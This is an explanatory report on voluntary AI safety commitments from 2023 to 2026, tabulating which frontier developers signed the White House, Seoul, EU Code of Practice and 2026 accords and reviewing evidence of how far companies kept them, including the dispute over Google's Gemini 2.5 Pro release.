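# Partial Participation in Voluntary AI Safety Commitments and Its Consequences

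## What it means to sign, partly sign or refuse a voluntary AI safety regime

A voluntary AI safety regime is a set of safety commitments that companies can decline to sign without legal penalty. Since 2023, governments have presented five prominent ones to the companies that build the most capable AI models: the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, and two documents from the autumn of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only large developers that have signed all five.

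These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. The Seoul commitments had a similar scope. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, they covered general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That standard changes every few months, and deciding who meets it is partly a matter of judgement. A reasonable list for late 2026 has twelve companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta; Elon Musk's xAI; Nvidia; Mistral in France; and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Nvidia's inclusion is the most debatable, since it mainly sells the chips the others train on.

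### Why governments asked for promises

In 2023 the US government had no law written for advanced AI models and no prospect of passing one quickly, but companies could make voluntary commitments sooner. In May, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made their commitments in public. The White House announced them in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Eight more companies followed in September, when the White House described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action".

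Supporters of the Seoul commitments also saw a need for regulation. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

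The EU already had a binding law, the AI Act, when it introduced its voluntary Code of Practice. The Act imposes duties on anyone who provides general-purpose AI models in the EU. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the Code as one way for a company to show that it complies, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than the alternatives. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. The Act is a legal backstop, a binding law that applies to a developer whether or not it signed the voluntary regime.

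By September 2026, the American idea of voluntary commitments as a bridge to law had faded. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump, who has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules, told reporters that the White House accord was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. In the accord's text, however, the companies allowed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

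### What a signature commits a company to

A signature on one of these documents is a public promise, though its form varies a good deal. Six executives signed the White House accord, and Trump posted the page of signatures on his social network. A company joins the Code of Practice by emailing a completed form to the AI Office. The UK government keeps a list of the Seoul signatories on its website.

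Breaking a voluntary commitment usually has no legal consequence. The law firm Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described the 2023 commitments as non-binding. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) notes that the 2026 accord has no penalties or timeline. The missing timeline may matter as much as the missing penalties, because nobody can show that a company is late without a deadline.

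At Seoul, each company promised to publish a safety framework, if it had not already done so, before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model nears that level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two of the best known. Each company also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. That is a large promise, but each company sets its own threshold.

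A successful voluntary regime works without penalties. Companies that had been setting their own rules agree on a shared minimum and publish information that outsiders can compare. Under the Paris Call, for instance, signatories agreed to release the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Legislators get a draft for later law that the industry has already said it can accept. A company that breaks its public commitments also risks its reputation with customers, staff and regulators, though the extent of the damage is hard to estimate. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected most of these benefits from the Seoul commitments: faster progress towards shared standards, a public better able to judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and better-informed policy. His forecast appeared in the UK government's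 own press release on the day of the announcement, so it came from a sympathetic source, and it doesn't show how companies behaved afterwards.

### Five positions that are easy to confuse

A list of signatories shows only whether a company has signed, but a company can hold at least five positions toward any one regime. Most companies hold different positions on different regimes.

A signatory is a company that has formally agreed to all of a regime's commitments. Anthropic is a signatory of the Code of Practice because it signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

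A partial signatory has formally agreed to some parts of a regime and declined the rest. This is possible only when the drafters have divided the document into parts that companies can sign separately. xAI is the only partial signatory among the twelve developers. It signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter but not the other two, so it must meet the AI Act's transparency and copyright requirements by what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means".

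A holdout is a frontier developer that was able to sign a regime and did not. Microsoft and Amazon are holdouts from the White House accord. Stan reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both attended the lunch on 29 September 2026 at which the other executives agreed the text. Their presence makes it hard to argue that the companies had no chance to sign, but it doesn't explain why they declined. Declining does not necessarily mean that they object to safety commitments in general, since both have published safety frameworks of the Seoul kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes these frameworks in its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

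Some developers are missing from a list of signatories because nobody asked them to sign. This position is the hardest to document, because the governments behind these regimes do not appear to have published their invitations. DeepSeek's absence from the White House accord is a likely example. All six signatories are American companies, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) covered the accord together with Trump's refusal to cooperate with China on the subject. It would be strange to say that DeepSeek refused the accord. But DeepSeek is a holdout on the Code of Practice, because any provider of general-purpose AI models may send in the form to sign it.

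Finally, a company can sign commitments and then not fulfil them. Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". In December 2025, METR still listed Zhipu among six signatories that had not published a safety framework. Both Zhipu and Anthropic are formally signatories, so a simple list shows no difference between them.

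Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept a promise only when the promise concerns something visible. Anyone can look for a safety framework on a company's website. In 2023 the companies also promised to invest in protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by hackers and insiders, but outsiders have much less evidence of whether they did. A company may also sign up to what it already does, in which case full compliance doesn't show that signing changed anything. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) noted that the six companies behind the accord had adopted several of its practices before they signed.

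### Who has signed what

Companies can join these regimes after they launch. Apple became the sixteenth company to join the White House commitments a year after the first seven, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The Seoul commitments began with sixteen companies. Nvidia, the American startup Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated the same day.

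The Paris Call is still open to new endorsements, and the governments that published it list slightly different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, omitting Sakana AI, and includes three more states. These differences do not affect the twelve developers covered here.

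Participation as of 10 November 2026, with the date of each list at the head of its column:

| Developer | White House 2023 (additions to July 2024) | Seoul 2024 (list of 7 February 2025) | EU Code 2025 (list of 9 September 2026) | White House accord (29 September 2026) | Paris Call (10 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
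| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (attended) | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (attended) | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter of three | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes (September 2023) | Yes (February 2025) | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |
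| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No |

A "No" means only that the company's name is absent. It covers holdouts and companies that never had an offer.

Seoul came closest to full coverage, with ten of the twelve companies. The White House commitments of 2023 have seven, the Code of Practice has six plus xAI, which signed only one chapter, the accord has six and the Paris Call has four. A longer list of signatories does not necessarily include more of the twelve. The Paris Call has more corporate signatories than the accord's six, but most of them, such as Synthesia and Black Forest Labs, are not among the twelve. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, singled out Google and Meta among the companies missing from the Call. Both count as holdouts for now, but the text remains open and either could still sign.

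The absences are too mixed to divide the industry into careful and careless companies. Google is missing only from the Paris Call and Microsoft only from the accord, two documents issued six weeks apart. Meta and Nvidia signed both White House documents and the Seoul commitments, but neither of the two European documents. Mistral signed in Europe and at Seoul but is on neither White House list. It may never have had the chance to join those lists, since the White House described the 2023 companies as "leading U.S. AI companies", although one of them, Cohere, is Canadian. Only DeepSeek and Alibaba signed none of the documents.

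A company that doesn't sign a voluntary regime has usually made some other safety commitments. Meta, for example, has not signed the Code of Practice, but it has published a safety framework, and the AI Act still applies to the general-purpose models it provides in the EU.

Observers disagree about how such gaps affect the commitments of the companies that did sign. Some argue that holdouts undermine the regime. Signatories pay for tests and accept delays that their rivals can skip, they come under pressure to relax, and the public is exposed to whatever the least careful developer releases. If that is right, we would expect signatories to loosen their safeguards as rivals outside the regime catch up. Others argue that holdouts leave the regime largely intact, because signatories mostly promised what they already meant to do and because some laws bind developers that never signed. In that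 case, we would expect signatories to keep to their practices whoever stays out, and it would be hard to tell from a developer's conduct which commitments it has signed.

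## The White House commitments of 2023: wide signature and uneven delivery

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments in three rounds. The first seven signed in July 2023, and the White House announced eight more that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, while preparing to release its Apple Intelligence features for the iPhone, according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024).

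The later rounds added only one of the twelve frontier developers, Nvidia. Many of the other new signatories were in different businesses. Palantir, for example, sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI mainly labels data for companies that train models.

Five of the twelve never signed: xAI, Mistral, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI is the only American company among them, and its absence is the hardest to interpret. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after the 2024 presidential election, could not establish whether the White House had ever asked xAI to join or whether its leaders had declined. xAI had plenty of time to sign, since the three rounds were spread over a year, but without evidence of an invitation it would be unfair to call it a holdout. The White House may never have approached the other four, which are foreign companies. It consulted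 twenty other governments while drafting the commitments, including France's but not China's, though nothing public suggests that it invited Mistral, which is French.

### What the companies promised

All sixteen companies made essentially the same eight promises:

1. To test their models before release by having staff and outside experts attack them, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and social harms such as bias.
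2. To share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. To protect unreleased model weights against theft, including theft by insiders.
4. To encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying them bounties.
5. To help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks.
6. To publish what their models can and cannot do, and what people should and should not use them for.
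7. To give priority to research on social risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. To build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a law firm's summary, points out that the model-specific promises in the July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, were therefore exempt from those promises. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. This was sensible because a company like Adobe might never build anything stronger than GPT-4 and would otherwise have promised very little.

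Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments. On the day of the announcement, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Davis Wright Tremaine saw one legal risk for companies that broke their commitments. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has previously treated broken public promises as such. But the agency would have to show what a company had promised, and a commitment "generally" to protecting children or advancing privacy is so vague that it is very hard to break.

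### The reviews after one year

Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* did the first check in July 2024, asking the seven original signatories what they had done to meet the commitments. All but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. She relied largely on the companies' own short answers, along with comments from outside researchers.

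Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which might be a precursor to self-copying.

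Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a single week. A whistleblower told the *Post* that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If that is right, OpenAI kept its promise to test before release but left little chance that it would change its plans because of the results. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, said the companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through.

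### Thirty indicators for sixteen companies

The most thorough assessment came in 2025 from Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator, and zero if the researchers found no such document or found one that was too vague. They counted only what companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

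Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments.

The scoring could be strict, as one indicator shows. The companies had promised to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. The longer version of the paper by Wang and colleagues records the decision for each company. OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Inflection failed because it had described restrictions on data and code but not on weights. Cohere failed because it had mentioned only its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. Anthropic failed because its Responsible Scaling Policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically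 apply them to weights. Anthropic probably did limit which staff could copy the weights of its best model but had not published a statement saying so.

The researchers weren't perfectly consistent. They gave Google the point for limiting access to "necessary personnel", though the reason they recorded, like Cohere's statement, does not mention weights. They gave Palantir the point automatically because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models.

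Different versions of the paper give average scores of 52%, 53% and 54%. The company and group scores below come from the published conference version, which gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results section. The 53.3% figure matches the detailed scores, which total 256 out of 480 points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and Nvidia scored 50%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points out of 30.

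The averages for each commitment, from the longer version except where noted, vary even more:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on social risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Help with large problems | 35% | 5 |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | 8 |
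| Security of model weights | 17% (abstract) or 23% (results) | 11 or 10 |

The average score for model weights is 23%, with ten companies at zero, if Palantir's automatic points count. Without those points, the average is 17%, with eleven companies at zero, which are the figures in the abstract. The lower average is more informative because Palantir had not shown that it protected any weights. No company other than Palantir got all three points, and only Anthropic had disclosed a programme to detect insider threats. Meta had announced that it intended to create one but had not shown that it existed.

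The high score for watermarks is similarly inflated. Half of the sixteen companies had flagship models that produced no sound or images, and the researchers gave those companies full marks. But the companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. Apple was the exception because it had said it would label AI-generated images but had not shown that it was doing so.

Companies most reliably kept the promises that suited their business. All sixteen published the capabilities of their models or systems, which they also do when advertising them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

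### Early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%, and Apple, the only company in the third group, scored 13.3%. Wang and colleagues found a similar divide between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%.

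These are nearly the same comparison, because six of the seven original signatories belonged to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, no better than Adobe or Stability AI. This is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early did little by itself. The Forum's members include some of the industry's largest companies, which have far more staff to run tests and write reports.

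Membership also raised the scores directly, because the researchers gave members one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points add 6.7 percentage points to a score, a small part of the gap of almost 34 percentage points.

### How far to trust the scores

A company that scored zero may still have acted, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies have good reason not to describe in detail how they secure model weights, since the description would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that, because at least one company met each security indicator, the others could probably have disclosed more. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the low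 score on outside reporting of flaws. A bounty programme works by attracting people to look for flaws, so a company has good reason to publicise it. Those zeros probably mean that the programmes did not exist or did not cover AI models.

The scores can also be too generous. OpenAI got full marks for outside reporting, partly for including model issues in its bounty programme, although Stein-Perlman had said in July 2024 that the programme excluded them. OpenAI may have changed the rules later that year, but the researchers cite its original announcement from 2023. They also ignored press reports, so the account of the rushed GPT-4o tests could not affect OpenAI's perfect score for red-teaming. For vague promises, they gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company acted against the promise elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child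 safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Automatic points matter a good deal near the bottom of the ranking. Half of Palantir's fourteen points, for example, are for commitments that the researchers thought did not apply to it. Every indicator also has the same weight, so a company loses as much for failing to support AI education as for failing to watch for insider theft. The overall percentage is therefore a poor measure of how safe a company is, and the scores for individual commitments are more useful.

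Later signatories had less time to deliver. This makes Apple very hard to judge, because it signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Timing matters much less for the September 2023 group, which had over fifteen months, only about two fewer than the first seven companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better.

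If so, their high scores are weak evidence of the effect of signing. The study has no comparison group of companies that never signed and no scores from before July 2023. Some of the credited work predates the commitments. Two of Meta's twenty points, for its climate research and AI courses, rest on documents from 2022. The study is good evidence of what signatories had disclosed by the end of 2024, but it cannot show how much of that work they would have done without signing.

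### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI after taking office in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments remained in place. The companies had said in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) that they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

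Before the inauguration, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stand by their commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied with general statements about working with government or building AI responsibly. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and FedScoop reported no answer from the other seven. The replies are a poor guide to conduct, since none of the three companies that reaffirmed their commitments had scored above the median of 50%, while Anthropic and Microsoft, which declined to comment, were among the top four.

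The experts FedScoop interviewed expected the new Trump administration to put less pressure on companies, but they disagreed about the consequences. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, predicted that safety would become a lower priority. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of these areas. The study's evidence ends three weeks before Trump took office, so it cannot settle the disagreement. In September 2026, his administration sought its own safety promises from companies and had them sign a new accord.

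Missing signatures were a small part of the problem with the 2023 commitments. Seven of the eight American frontier developers signed, but those seven had public evidence for only 71% of the indicators. Across all sixteen signatories, evidence was missing for 224 of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. The companies had surely done some of this work without disclosing it, but outsiders can't tell how much. If xAI, the eighth developer, had signed, it would have added another set of promises that nobody was checking. The White House would probably have gained more by asking the existing signatories to account for each promise. Wang and colleagues suggest a public report six months after signing, and Anthropic already had a web page that matched each of its commitments to what it had done.

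## The Seoul commitments of 2024: companies that signed and did not publish

Signatories of the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Twenty companies eventually signed, and twelve had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the first sixteen signatories on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the people behind the commitments had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on the Friday before the Paris summit opened.

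The text published by the UK government has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four describe a procedure. A company assesses the risks of each frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds in advance at which severe risks would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples of what would exceed them. It describes the safeguards that would keep a model below the thresholds and the steps it will take if a model reaches them. If safeguards cannot keep a model below the thresholds, the company does not develop or deploy it.

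In the remaining paragraphs, companies promised to keep improving their methods, to give staff clear responsibility for the work and to tell the public how they were carrying it out. Under paragraph VIII, they also committed to explaining how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in their risk assessments.

Signatories also reaffirmed the eight White House promises of 2023, almost item for item. xAI and Mistral had not signed those promises in 2023, so they took them on in Seoul.

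The commitments let companies withhold sensitive commercial details if disclosure would do more harm than the public benefit justifies, and change their approach later if they publicly explain why. The scope leaves a bigger gap, because the commitments cover only the most advanced models and a company with weaker ones has little to assess. Several signatories were probably in that position, but it is a poor excuse for publishing nothing, because Magic and G42 wrote frameworks before they had trained a frontier model. Both promised to start the full tests for dangerous capabilities once their models came close to the frontier.

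### Who published, and when

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) named three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as having already released detailed policies.

Others published as the deadline approached. A copy of METR's tracker in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* gives 3 February 2025 for Meta's framework and 8 February for Microsoft's, two days before the summit opened. METR's own list, dated 8 February, gave eight companies as examples: the five above plus Amazon, G42 and xAI. By March, a new edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft. The other four came from Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia, and some of these may also have met the deadline, since METR's February list was not exhaustive. Nvidia had signed only three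 days before the deadline, so a few weeks' delay would be forgivable.

In December 2025 the total was still twelve. The table sorts all twenty signatories by what METR had found by then, with the ten that count as frontier developers in a separate column.

| Position in December 2025 | Frontier developers | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver |
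| Published something else | None | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | Mistral, Zhipu | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute |

IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI but had not written a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, which has little to do with the risks the Seoul text addresses. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, which brings its total to eight of twenty signatories that broke the promise. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, none of which had published a framework, but the other five came from France, the United States, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

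The timing is better evidence that a voluntary commitment changed conduct than anything in the record of the White House commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. Meta and Microsoft might have written theirs anyway, but it is unlikely that both chose the week before the summit by chance. But the deadline worked only once. After March 2025, companies had no new date to meet and faced no penalty for having missed the old one, and no other signatory had joined METR's list by December.

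The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found worse compliance. It checked the first sixteen signatories nine days after the summit opened, and most had missed at least one component of the promise. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, so a company could fail this test even if it had published something by the deadline.

Most of the visible changes in 2026 came from companies that had already published frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the US and the EU approached. Its reviewers still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic revised its policy most often, releasing version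 3.0 in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 by November.

It is less clear whether any of the six companies that had published nothing by December 2025 have published a framework since. Mistral is the most likely to have written one, because it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers of the most capable models to give a framework to the AI Office. Giving it to a regulator does not fulfil the Seoul commitment, though, because that commitment was meant to make the frameworks public.

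### Two versions of the duty to stop

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which companies' frameworks contain conditions for halting a model's development and which contain conditions for halting its deployment. Six of the twelve frameworks contain both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia have them only for halting development, and Cohere has neither.

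The duty to stop varies a good deal even among the six. Microsoft promises in one sentence that if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause both development and deployment until its safeguards have improved enough to meet the risk. Microsoft has wide discretion to decide what counts as sufficient, but it has promised to stop once it decides that its safeguards fall short.

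Version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, takes a different approach. In the passage that METR quotes on halting, Google describes when it will go ahead. When a model can give real help to someone planning a cyberattack, Google will treat the risk as acceptable if, "for example", its safeguards have reduced the danger to an appropriate level and the model weights are secure enough. Google can consider the weights secure enough if their security meets the level it recommends or matches that of other models with similar capabilities, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

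Google would presumably hold back a model that met none of these conditions, but they are only examples, so it could find another reason to proceed without breaking its own rules. The comparison with other models also makes Google's standard depend partly on what its rivals do. If a new model's safeguards failed against determined hackers, Microsoft would have to pause, while Google's managers could still argue that the remaining risk was proportionate to the benefits. METR records both companies as having conditions for halting, so a table of yes-or-no answers does not show this difference.

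OpenAI's framework calls for halting development if a model reaches the highest capability level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decisions about release, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The framework is clearer than most about who decides, but the person deciding also runs the company that would sell the model.

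*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found the same looseness across the industry. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, because they used words like "severe" without giving any way to measure them.

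Nuclear power had decades to develop its methods, so a young industry will score badly by comparison. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies had written down, and companies may do more or less than that. Cohere came last partly because its framework is mostly about harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, with little on catastrophes. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion, which is three times the median.

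### Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had published a framework and eight other signatories had not, yet British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. According to *TIME*, Google offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told *TechCrunch* that Google had already run safety tests but regarded the release as "experimental" and would publish a card at the full launch. *Fortune* (2025) then asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had been involved. Google said it had tested the model before release but did not say whether the institute had been involved.

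Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers in the update but did not name them.

That summer, British ministers were asked in a parliamentary question what assessment they had made of Google's compliance. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the answer that Feryal Clark, a minister in the technology department, gave on 7 July. She said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed a framework that Google had recently published, but she did not say whether Google had complied.

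On 29 August, sixty parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. The number of signatures later rose to 63. The signatories asked Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to name the agencies and outside groups that test each model, with dates.

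Google rejected the accusation. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the AI Security Institute and other outside groups tested its models. Google told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

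PauseAI's case against Google is stronger on some paragraphs of the commitments than on others. Its background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argues that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, and explicitly broke paragraph VIII. The first charge is fairly weak, because Google says it tested the model before release and paragraph I only asks companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". No paragraph sets a deadline for publishing the results of tests on a particular model.

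The charge under paragraph VIII is much stronger. Google did not explain the government's role for five months, even when a journalist asked. Its best defence is that this paragraph has no deadline either, so an explanation in August still counts. But August was too late for anyone who wanted to know in March whether the government had checked the model before millions of people used it.

Other signatories had similar lapses. TIME noted that xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and that OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after launch. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That argument relies on the same gap in scope as the Seoul text, and it may well be correct, since OpenAI had stronger models at the time. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group had concentrated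 on Google because it was close by; DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Google seems to have acted differently with its next major model. A January 2026 question in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to Google giving the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 3 before deployment. The letter may have helped, although Google could have had other reasons. The same question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Outsiders therefore still depend on the companies to disclose who tested which models.

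### Signing without delivering, compared with refusing

When a company signs and doesn't deliver, critics can still hold it to the text it signed, which they can't do with a company like DeepSeek that never signed the Seoul commitments. The parliamentarians could quote paragraph VIII to Google, and within hours of their letter's release Google had disclosed facts it had withheld since the spring. A signatory can also still deliver late, and it will find it harder to argue that safety frameworks are a bad idea after publicly accepting the principle.

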